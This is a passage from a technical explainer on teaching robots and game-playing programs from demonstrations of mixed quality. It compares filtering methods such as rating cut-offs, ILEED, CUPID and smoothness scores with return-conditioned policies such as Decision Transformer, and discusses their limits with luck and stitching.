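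In this stage, it first learned from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. This fine-tuning raised its win rate against a built-in opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match.

The three fine-tuned clones, one for each of the game's races, had an average rating of 3,699 against people online. This put them above 84% of players but far below the 6,200-rated players whose games they had last trained on. If about 16% of players are above 3,699 and 22% are above the first cut-off of 3,500, nearly three-quarters of the players who met that cut-off were stronger than the clones. AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% only after it had also learned from games against versions of itself.

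*AlphaStar Unplugged* separates the effects of the two cut-offs. The table shows the win rates of memoryless clones against a built-in opponent. An episode is one player's side of a game.

| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Rated above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
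| Rated above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players rated above 6200 | 89% |

Raising the cut-off to 6000 removed almost 98% of the episodes, and the clone got worse even though the remaining players were better. A tenth of the full dataset was enough for nearly the best result, but *AlphaStar Unplugged* reports that performance dropped markedly with much smaller sets. Fine-tuning avoids most of this loss because the clone first learns the basics of the game from all players, then shifts towards the habits of the best.

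Keeping only the wins halved the data again for little gain in skill. Vinyals and colleagues give Blizzard's formula for the chance that a player rated r beats one rated r′, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r'}{568}\right)$$

A player rated 100 points above the opponent wins only 57% of the time, so the winners of such games are rated on average just 7 points above the midpoint of the two players' ratings. Results are an even weaker guide to skill when the games come from different levels. *AlphaStar Unplugged* points out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

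### Clips of good driving

Driving companies can select individual moments of good driving instead of selecting good drivers. A passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, reproduced on Philip Greenspun's blog (2023), describes a Tesla network that learned to drive from customers' videos. Shroff, who worked on the project, said the network would not be limited to the skill of the average driver, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

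Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting an application to European regulators, likewise describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It says the training data include critical situations that most drivers may never encounter. Grading each response separately, instead of the driver's whole record, could in principle keep an ordinary driver's skilful escape from a skid in the training data. Neither source compares the network with one trained on unselected driving, so they don't show how much selecting the driving helped.

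## How can good demonstrations be found when nobody has rated them?

Vinyals and colleagues could use player ratings to choose whose games AlphaStar learned from, but most robot recordings have no ratings. Suppose nine operators pick up a cup by its handle and a tenth picks it up by its rim. The tenth may be an expert with a steadier grip or an eccentric who spills more. The recorded actions are the same in both cases, so finding the good demonstrations always requires an extra assumption about what good behaviour looks like.

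*Imitating the Imperfect* describes each demonstrator's records as a mixture of two behaviours:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

Here ρ_i(s, a) is how often action a in situation s appears in demonstrator i's records, and α_i is the share of those records that come from the good behaviour. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad" and replace every α_i with 1 − α_i, the formula gives the same ρ_i(s, a).

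The method proposed there, LEOS-IL, sorts the records into two groups by relying on some demonstrators producing one kind more often than others do. An expert then checks five records to identify the good group, though checking just one worked about as well. The researchers tested the method on simulated walking and swimming robots with six artificial demonstrators. When the demonstrators' shares of good records ranged from 10% to 90%, the sorting was at least 99.9% accurate. When every demonstrator's share was between 5% and 15%, only 43% to 79% of the records labelled good were good, although further training in the simulator raised this to at least 88%. All the bad records came from one half-trained program, so the method had only two behaviours to separate, whereas real operators make many kinds of mistake.

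### Agreement as a sign of skill

An older approach treats agreement as evidence of skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1979 forerunner by Dawid and Skene, who estimated observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rate against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

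A simple case with yes-or-no questions shows why this can work. If observers i and j are right with probabilities p_i and p_j, make independent errors and are equally accurate on both kinds of question, the share of questions on which they agree, A_ij, satisfies:

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose two observers agree with each other on 82% of questions, and each agrees with a third on 58%. Accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% fit these figures, but so do 10%, 10% and 40%, the same ambiguity as before. Researchers choose the first solution by assuming that people are right more often than they are wrong. Once the accuracies are known, the best vote weights each observer by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that observer's accuracy, so one observer who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

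The formula also requires the observers' errors to be independent. Two observers who have learned the same mistake agree more often, so the formula overestimates their accuracy.

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, extends this idea to actions. It models each demonstrator as mixing the best policy, π*, with random choices among the |A| possible actions:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

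The expertise level ρ_i(s) is 1 if demonstrator i follows the best policy in situation s and 0 if they act at random. It depends on how well the demonstrator's skills match those the situation requires. The program learns the demonstrators' skills, the skills each situation requires and the policy together, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. In robot tasks, the movements of a less expert demonstrator scatter more widely around the best movement.

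In one example from Beliaev and colleagues, the best policy takes the first of three actions 80% of the time. One demonstrator does the same, while the other takes it only 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions. A policy trained to imitate both takes it 60% of the time. Their method, ILEED, recovers the 80% by treating the weaker demonstrator as following the best policy one-seventh of the time and choosing at random otherwise. But the records from this situation would fit equally well if the best policy always took the first action and the demonstrators followed it 70% and 10% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues proved that records from other situations can rule out such alternatives, if the skills needed in each situation are known and overlap enough.

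ILEED can find one expert among demonstrators who act almost entirely at random. In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, one of ten artificial demonstrators followed a trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine followed it 1% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain behavioral cloning. The poor demonstrators don't explain the whole gap, because cloning earned only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent.

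The results with human demonstrators are less clear. On Square, ILEED succeeded 6.7 to 8 percentage points more often than Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent clone when both learned from one pair of operators. With two pairs, the gain was about 4 points, and with all six operators there was none. If the gains came from distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones, we would expect the gains to grow with the range of skill.

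In another test, Beliaev and colleagues sorted Lichess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED each group's moves from endgames with only kings and pawns, without indicating which groups were stronger. ILEED's expertise estimates were in the right order, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, but the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The policy it learned was poor, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move.

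### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

Someone who cannot rate demonstrators may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. T-REX, the method of *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward from such comparisons. If attempt j ranks above attempt i, the loss for that pair is:

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

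R(τ) is the total learned reward of attempt τ. As *SLOT-V* (2022) points out, this turns reward learning into a classification problem with two possible answers. A second program then practises the task by trial and error to maximise the learned reward.

Suppose a robot walks 2, 4 and 6 metres in three attempts, ranked from worst to best, and the learned reward is w points per metre. If w is 0, each pair of attempts has a loss of 0.69. If w is 1, the loss is 0.13 for each pair two metres apart and 0.02 for the pair four metres apart. If w is −1, the losses rise to 2.13 and 4.02. Training therefore makes w positive, and a program that maximises this reward will try to make the robot walk further than 6 metres, the longest demonstration. But if the robot also leaned further forward in its longer walks, the reward might favour leaning, and the program could learn to make the robot fall forward.

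In simulated running and hopping tasks, T-REX performed significantly better than the demonstrations it learned from, but it still needed somebody to rank them. D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), makes its own ranking. It trains a clone of the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and ranks the noisier attempts lower. This assumes that the clone performs better than chance and that any behavior the noise disrupts is worth keeping. Attempts that preserve a habit shared by all the demonstrators therefore rank near the top, even if the habit is a mistake.

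Researchers now use T-REX and D-REX mainly for comparison. In 2025 and 2026, robotics researchers have often scored the demonstrations and cloned the best ones, which requires neither a learned reward nor trial-and-error training. Others still train by trial and error but no longer use a single learned reward.

### Beating each demonstration on every count

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, took the second course. Satisficing means settling for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. They assume that every demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, so an attempt that beats it on every cost is acceptable too. The engineer lists the costs, such as a spacecraft's distance from its landing pad and how fast it rotates, and the policy trains to reduce this penalty:

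$$\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k - \tilde f_k) + 1\big)$$

Here f_k is the policy's cost of type k, f̃_k is the demonstration's, and α_k sets the margin by which the policy's cost must be lower. Suppose every α_k is 1 and a demonstration landed 3 metres from the pad while rotating at 2 degrees per second. A policy that lands 1 metre away but rotates at 3 degrees per second has a penalty of 2, all of it for rotation. The penalty disappears only when the rotation falls to 1 degree per second. Demonstrations that the policy beats by the margin stop affecting its training, so the good ones guide it without anyone having to identify them.

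Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each from a partly trained program. The version that trains in the simulator scored above the average demonstration on all five tasks, and its average beat the best demonstration on two. Standard T-REX beat the average demonstration on three tasks but failed badly on the other two. When people landed the spacecraft with a game controller, the satisficing policy averaged 193 points, compared with 173 for the people and below zero for every other method tested. The four other versions of the satisficing method scored between −487 and 6 there, so the result depended heavily on which version was used.

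The list of costs takes the place of a rating. If the engineer leaves out fuel use, training does not teach the policy to save fuel.

### Tracing success back to the demonstrations

Another approach is to judge demonstrations by their effect on the clone. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a clone's expected return would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the clone for every demonstration would take too long, so the method uses influence functions, which use the slopes of the training loss to predict how a small change in the data would alter the network.

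1. Train a clone on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it m times and score each run τ_i as R(τ_i) = 1 for a success or −1 for a failure.
3. For each demonstration ξ, estimate I(τ_i, ξ), the amount by which giving it more weight would make the clone's actions in run i more probable.
4. Average the results, keep the highest-scoring demonstrations and train a new clone on them.

Apart from a constant factor, the score is:

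$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\tau_i)\,I(\tau_i,\xi)$$

Suppose the clone succeeds in six runs out of ten. If a demonstration has an influence of 0.3 on each success and 0.5 on each failure, its score is (6 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = −0.02, so it is a candidate for removal. Agia and colleagues report that clones trained on less than a third of the robomimic data, chosen this way, could match the best published results.

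In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) replaced the test runs with a small set of demonstrations known to be good. Their method gives a recorded action a high score if learning from it would change the network much as learning from one of the good examples would. It then averages the scores over each attempt and keeps or drops the whole attempt. Choosing single actions instead produced worse clones, and in early trials it favoured grasping over the reaching that came before it.

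Lee and colleagues tested this on the recordings in which one operator either placed a can in the correct bin or tossed it away. With ten good examples as a guide, policies trained to imitate the selected attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative method. On a real robot picking up a banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. These tests were easier than ordinary use because the unwanted recordings were outright failures instead of clumsy successes, and because the researchers kept exactly as many attempts as there were successes, a number that a user may not know.

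Influence scores did less well when another group tested them. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* compared several filters on robomimic and on recordings by 15 people without robotics training. Across eight comparisons, discarding the half of the data that CUPID ranked lowest gave an average success rate of 53%, compared with 58% for using everything. One possible reason is that a policy cloned from poor recordings rarely succeeds, which leaves few successes to trace back to the data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CUPID also lowered success in one comparison on Square, from 87% to 77%, where there were many successes to trace.

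### Smooth movement as a sign of skill

The least demanding filters need neither a trained clone nor test runs. *Learning from the Best* bases its two scores on research into human movement, which finds that skilled people reach for things smoothly. Unskilled people make larger corrections, and larger muscle commands produce more random error. The first score breaks the arm's speed into slow and fast oscillations and penalises the fast ones. The second measures how far the arm's path departs from a smoothed version of itself. It treats periods with and without an object in the gripper separately so that it does not penalise the jolt of contact.

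The best gains were large, but neither score helped in every case. In the two-armed task mentioned earlier, filtering by the oscillation score raised success from 39% to 55%. On Square, filtering the recordings of all six operators brought no improvement. In a block-pushing task on a real robot, clones trained on the 100 smoothest of 200 demonstrations, as measured by the path score, succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 68% for all 200 and 59% for random sets of 100. The results for the random sets show that the gain came from the choice of demonstrations, not from using fewer of them, although each clone was tested in only 25 trials.

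*An Efficient Metric* uses a simpler score, the total power of the hand's movement across all frequencies, and treats a low score as a sign of skill. The table shows success rates for clones that received exact object positions and learned from the 15 untrained people.

| Training set | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 31% | 44% |
| Half, chosen by CUPID | 21% | 27% |
| Half, chosen by human quality labels | 71% | 73% |
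| Half, chosen by total power | 86% | 79% |

The score takes about ten seconds to compute for a whole dataset, while CUPID takes six hours. The score also helped when five older adults, most of them in their eighties, taught a robot to open a microwave. Using it to discard 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

This score probably doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on which positions the hand visited and how many time steps it took, not on the order of the positions. Shuffling the positions at random would make the movement jerky but leave the total unchanged. A slow attempt, however, scores worse than a fast one along the same path. The filter may therefore work mostly by removing slow attempts, which would help with untrained users but could also discard the recoveries that a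 clone needs.

### An audit of seven scores

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) tested seven automatic scores on simulated demonstrations in which a scripted arm carried an object to a goal. 40% of the demonstrations contained a planted defect. In one test, the defects were shaking, detours or an early end to the recording. In the other, the gripper opened mid-carry and dropped the object.

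The table gives the chance that each score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often clones succeeded after each score had filtered out early drops. The first two scores take into account where the arm went, and the others use only its actions.

| Score | Detects shaking, detours and early ends | Detects early drops | Clone's success after filtering early drops |
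|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to similar demonstrations | 87% | 86% | 48.0% |
| Match with the typical path | 53% | 76% | 37.3% |
| Unusual combinations of action statistics | 97% | 54% | 35.3% |
| Length | 63% | 50% | 38.7% |
| Variety of actions | 0% | 47% | 30.7% |
| Combination of action-based measures | 0% | 29% | 32.0% |
| Smoothness | 48% | 24% | 27.3% |

Without filtering, clones succeeded 36.0% of the time, and removing exactly the defective demonstrations raised this to 62.7%. Filtering with the best score recovered less than half of that gain, and none of the action-based scores clearly helped. Smoothness ranked a demonstration that dropped the object above a clean one about three times out of four. Good detection did not guarantee a better clone, since matching the typical path found most of the drops but barely improved success.

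The score for variety of actions separated shaky demonstrations from clean ones almost perfectly, but it ranked the shaky ones higher. Reversing it would have made it an excellent detector, and a few labelled examples would have shown that it needed reversing. LEOS-IL resolves the same ambiguity by consulting an expert.

An early drop is a shared mistake, so it doesn't tend to cancel out as scattered mistakes like shaking do. The audit used early drops partly because action-based scores were likely to miss them, so it is not surprising that those scores failed. The size of the harm is more informative, but it comes from one simple task and three training runs per score. With so few runs, the scores that appear to make the clone worse than no filtering may not actually do so.

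### When most demonstrators share an error

Even the audit was an easy test in one respect, because 60% of its demonstrations were clean. A majority vote keeps an error that most people share, and methods based on agreement can make it worse. Suppose six demonstrators always choose B, which is wrong, four always choose A, which is right, and a third action is available. A plain clone chooses A 40% of the time. ILEED can fit the records by treating the six as perfect experts and the four as acting at random, which gives an average loss of 0.44. The loss is higher if it treats the four as the experts (0.66) or everyone as equally expert (0.67). ILEED therefore always chooses B, unless the four have proved more reliable in other situations.

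Methods that assume mistakes are scattered fail when many demonstrators make the same one. ILEED does not need most demonstrations to be good, as the grid example with a single expert shows, but it does need the bad ones to differ from one another. Filters that favour typical demonstrations fail in a similar way, because they treat people who avoid the common error as outliers. *An Efficient Metric* names three earlier methods that assume most demonstrations are good. D-REX would rank the common error highly because noise disrupts it, and smoothness scores would keep it if people made it smoothly.

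Evidence from outside the group can expose the error. CUPID can detect it if the clone fails when it chooses B but sometimes chooses A and succeeds. Lee and colleagues' method can detect it if the trusted examples contain A, and T-REX can if the person ranking the attempts knows that B is wrong. All three methods still need some form of rating, but only for a few test runs, examples or comparisons rather than for every demonstrator.

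If all ten people choose B, no filter can recover A. T-REX and the satisficing method could still find A through practice, but only if the learned reward or the engineer's list of costs penalizes B.

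## Can a model trained on everyone be told to get a high score?

Filtering discards whatever the rejected demonstrators knew. A return-conditioned policy learns from every attempt and takes the score as an input. Nobody has to judge which demonstrators are skilled, and the policy can learn how the task works even from bad attempts.

### Scores as commands

Programs that learn by trial and error usually predict how much reward each action will bring and pick the action with the highest prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. A network receives a command such as "get 10 points within 50 steps" and outputs an action.

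The training examples come from recordings of past runs, with the commands added in hindsight. If a recording shows a program earning 10 points between steps 200 and 250, its action at step 200 is an example of how to obey the command "earn 10 points in the next 50 steps." Every pair of moments in a recording supplies such an example, so a single run of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million by Schmidhuber's count. Poor runs are usable too, because they are correct examples of how to get a poor score.

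Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working method. If there are few possible situations, the policy can be found by counting:

$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N_a(s,d,h)}{N(s,d,h)}$$

Here N(s, d, h) is the number of recorded stretches that start in situation s, last h steps and earn d points, and N_a(s, d, h) is the number of those that begin with action a. In their toy example, one action earns 2 points but forces a loss of 1 point on the next step, while another earns 1 point and ends the attempt. A command for 2 points in one step selects the first action, and a command for 1 point in one step selects the second. A command for 1 point in two steps selects the first.

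Counting doesn't work when nobody has earned exactly d points in h steps from the current situation, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to handle those cases. As the program acts, it subtracts each reward from the points still requested and each step from the time left. The program learned from its own attempts by keeping the best ones and setting new targets to match or slightly beat them.

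### Decision Transformer and RvS

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed sets of recordings. For each time step, their transformer receives the points still to be earned in the attempt, the situation and the action. It predicts the next action from the most recent steps, up to 30 in most of the video games they tested. During training, the points still to be earned come from the recording. Afterwards, the engineer sets the starting figure, for instance to an expert's score.

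Many tasks don't need a transformer. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) used a plain two-layer network that receives only the current situation and the request. On simulated running, hopping and walking, it averaged 54.7 points, against 57.0 for Decision Transformer, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. They also trained versions that take a goal, such as a location in a maze, instead of a score.

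### How a request reweights the demonstrators

With unlimited data, all of these policies follow the same formula, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived from Bayes' rule. Let β(a | s) be the share of demonstrators who take action a in situation s, and let g be an attempt's score. Training pushes the policy towards P(a | s, g), the share taking action a among the attempts that passed through s and scored g. There are two ways to write the share of attempts in s that both take a and score g:

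$$P(a \mid s,g)\,P(g \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a)$$

Dividing by P(g | s) gives the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The policy reweights the demonstrators' behaviour by how often each action led to the requested score. In the earlier example of ten people, one of the six who chose A and all three who chose B scored high. Four of the ten scored high, so when asked for a high score, the policy chooses A with probability 0.6 × (1/6)/0.4, or 25%, and B with probability 0.3 × 1/0.4, or 75%.

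The formula doesn't include average scores, so a popular action that seldom works can get as much weight as a rare action that usually works. P(g | s, a) also depends on what the demonstrators did next, so an excellent action gets little credit if the people who took it tended to blunder soon afterwards.

### Compared with cloning the top tenth

Requesting a high score sounds much like cloning only the high-scoring attempts. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues ranked attempts by score and cloned the top 10%, 25%, 40% or 100% of the data. The first row of the table averages scores across eight datasets from simulated robots, on the scale described above. The other rows are Atari video games, where 100 is a professional player's score.

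| Test | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 54.9 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

(The paper prints an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer on the robots, but its eight results average 54.9.)

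On the robots, cloning the top tenth did as well as conditioning. Many of these datasets hold a million time steps, so a tenth is plenty. The Atari datasets hold 500,000 steps per game, and a tenth of that was far too little. Decision Transformer beat cloning in three of the four games. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because it also learns from attempts unlike the one requested. The size of its lead in Breakout is uncertain, since the three training runs differed widely.

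The gap between conditioning and plain cloning on the robots is partly due to a weak baseline. On one dataset of a running robot, Chen and colleagues' plain clone scored 4.3 and Decision Transformer scored 36.6. Emmons and colleagues carefully tuned a plain clone on that task, and it also scored 36.6.

If the only possible scores are success and failure, requesting a success should be nearly equivalent to cloning only the successful attempts. In one test, a program had to pick up a key, cross a room and open a door. Trained on 10,000 attempts made up of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. A clone of only the successful attempts succeeded 95.1% of the time, and a clone of all the attempts succeeded 1.6% of the time.

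Networks conditioned on a score did much worse on demonstrations by people. Emmons and colleagues used three sets of recordings in which people steered a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave. Networks conditioned on a score averaged 1.0 points, compared with 51.5 for plain clones, 36.7 for clones of the top tenth, and 54.0 for networks conditioned on the goal. The requested score may have caused the low average, because it was set to 110 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

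An engineer who clones only the top attempts has to choose what percentage to keep, and Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best percentage requires testing the clones. Conditioning on a score has a similar problem, since Emmons and colleagues tuned the requested score for each task.

### A gamble that pays one time in ten

Suppose a safe action always earns 1 point, while a gamble earns 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the engineer requests 5 points, the formula gives the safe action zero probability, because that action never earns 5. The policy then always gambles and scores 0.5 points on average, half of what the safe action earns. More data won't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

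Requesting 1 point would solve the problem here if the engineer knew the 5s were luck. In other cases, no request works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice that can only succeed or fail. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the demonstrators take the good one only 10% of the time. If the engineer requests a success, the good action gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad action 0.9 × 0.1. The policy therefore splits evenly between them and succeeds half the time. That is better than the demonstrators' 18%, but always taking the good action would give 90%.

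In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) measured this problem on three tasks. The first is a one-step choice between a sure point and two gambles, one of which wins a point half the time but loses heavily on average. In the second, the program plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games come from a near-perfect player who moves first and can force a win, and the rest come from a player who only drops pieces in the rightmost column, hoping the opponent won't block it. The third is a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random.

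In the table, 1 is the best possible average on every task. The value-based method learns how much reward to expect from each action.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Value-based method | Conditioned on averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's text, Decision Transformer never averaged more than 0.2 in Connect Four, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, but the results table lists 0.8. The lower figure seems more likely, since a simpler network conditioned on the result scored 0.24. Either way, a model asked for a win copies the hopeful player's lucky games along with the near-perfect player's sound ones.

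In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps did not improve Decision Transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists the problem as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

### Conditioning on averages

The last column of the table shows ESPER, the repair that Paster and colleagues proposed. It replaces each attempt's score with an average over similar attempts.

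1. A network sorts the attempts into groups. Its training rewards groups that help predict the player's actions and penalises groups that help predict the random events that follow.
2. A second network estimates the average score of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on those averages in place of the original scores.

The penalty in the first step removes the luck. A group made up only of winning gambles would reveal how each gamble turned out, so the winning and losing gambles have to share a group. In the example above, every gamble then has a score of 0.5 and every safe action has a score of 1. The highest score in the data is now 1, and requesting it selects the safe action.

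Paster and colleagues also proved when a request can be met reliably. Knowing that an attempt reached the requested score must give no information about how the random events in it turned out. Schmidhuber had suggested in 2019 that commands refer to expected rewards, so that a few lucky experiences would not mislead the network.

ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail where the environment is hard to predict. It also trains two networks against each other, which makes it sensitive to its settings, and different runs can group the attempts differently.

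### A guarantee for nearly predictable tasks

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the requested score. The task lasts H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the theorem has three assumptions:

1. Coverage: from every starting situation, at least a share α of the demonstrators' attempts earn exactly the requested score.
2. Near-determinism: each action has one usual result in each situation, and the chance of any other result is at most ε.
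3. Consistency: after each step, the program lowers the request by the reward it has just received.

With unlimited data, the shortfall then satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here f(s₁) is the score requested in the starting situation s₁, averaged over the possible starts, and J(π_f) is the policy's expected score. Suppose a task has ten steps and an action doesn't have its usual result once in a thousand times. If a tenth of the attempts reached the requested score, the policy's expected score is at most 1.2 points below it. If only one attempt in a hundred reached it, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing in a task worth at most 10. Requesting a rare score is risky because it is more likely to have been the result of luck.

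If nothing is random, ε is 0 and the policy gets exactly the score the engineer requests. Requesting the best possible score then produces the best possible policy, provided that some attempts in the dataset reached that score. But the dataset may have to be enormous to include even one such attempt.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a task that begins with a choice between two routes. On the better route, each right action earns 1 point, but the demonstrators take the right action only 10% of the time. On the worse route, each right action earns half a point, and they take it 50% of the time. After one wrong action on either route, the demonstrator earns no more points.

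The worse route produces most of the low scores, so requesting a low score favours it. Only a request for more than H/2 points favours the better route, because the worse one cannot pay that much. To earn that many points, a demonstrator needs more than H/2 right actions in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The number of attempts needed is therefore on the order of:

$$10^{H/2}$$

For a task of 20 steps, that is ten billion attempts, even though nothing in the task is random. A value-based method avoids this because it needs examples only of the individual steps. It can calculate the return from a sequence of correct actions even if that sequence never appears in the data.

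The same weakness appeared in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The recordings were random walks, which usually lost more reward in the ring than they gained at the goal. No return-conditioned policy learned to earn a positive score. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, these policies did well, though a value-based method did better.

### Good halves of two attempts

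Suppose two recorded attempts pass through the same doorway. The first earns 9 points before the doorway and 1 after it, and the second earns 3 before and 6 after. Following the first attempt up to the doorway and the second from there would earn 15 points, but the best recorded total is 10.

If the engineer requests 10, the policy starts like the first attempt and earns 9. The remaining request is then 1, which matches the first attempt's poor second half, so the policy copies that half too. Requesting 15 doesn't help, because no recorded attempt has a total score of 15.

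Combining parts of different attempts is called stitching. Value-based methods stitch by working backwards. The doorway is worth 6 points, because that is the most anyone earned from there, so the first attempt's opening is worth 9 + 6 = 15 points.

A long memory can make stitching harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded some simulated attempts that began at the start and went past the turning that led to the goal, and others that began elsewhere and reached the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, but Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input included where it had come from, and every recorded attempt with that history had continued past the turning. Memory that helps a clone keep to one demonstrator's style can also keep it on that demonstrator's bad route.

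RvS also failed once the data included a third kind of attempt, which headed in the wrong direction from the start. It had succeeded earlier by following the demonstrators' usual behaviour until it reached a familiar area near the goal, and the requested score had contributed little.

### Two replies

Telling the model where to go instead of what score to get can help. Emmons and colleagues tested this in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross mazes after learning from attempts that mostly cover other journeys. Decision Transformer succeeded 19.8% of the time and RvS conditioned on the score 25.6%. A model that imitated only the successful attempts reached 41.4%, the best value-based method 50.6%, and RvS conditioned on the goal's location 53.5%. A location may help the network generalise because it indicates where to go next, but the engineer has to know the destination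 in advance. Chess has no equivalent destination, because a player can win in countless final positions.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) still request a score, but at each step they reset the request to the highest remaining score that anyone recorded from the current situation. In the doorway example, the request is 10 at the start and 6 at the doorway. The model earns 9 before the doorway and finishes with 15. They proved that this does at least as well as lowering the request in the usual way, and in their tests it beat both RvS and Decision Transformer.

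The basic version can still start badly. If the second attempt had earned 8 points after the doorway, its total of 11 would be the highest, so the method would copy its weak opening and finish with 11 instead of 17. Liu and colleagues proved that a version looking more steps ahead can find the best policy the data allow. But requesting the highest recorded score makes luck a bigger problem. In the gamble above, the method would request 5 and always gamble, so the guarantee they proved cannot hold when chance decides the score.

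### Have newer models solved the problem?

Larger networks might learn to stitch experience together without a special method. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained programs to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Programs that learned from the outcomes of whole attempts could also stitch, an ability usually credited to methods that work backwards step by step. Network size mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

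However, performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. These programs also learned values and trained on their own attempts at the task, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger return-conditioned policy could stitch together fixed recordings.

The recent evidence on Decision Transformer itself is less encouraging. In a maze test in *QHyer* (2026), it went towards the wrong corner, while a value-based method trained on the same data reached the goal. That comparison shows only example routes, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also calls stitching the approach's central limitation.

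Most proposed fixes add information that the raw score lacks. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists methods that generate intermediate waypoints, vary the length of the memory or replace the recorded scores with estimated values. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) changes the data instead. It looks for points where one robot recording could usefully join another and uses a learned model to check that the robot could physically move from one to the other. This can link a failed attempt to a successful ending. A policy trained on the joined recordings no longer has to do the stitching itself.

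### Requests for more than anyone has scored

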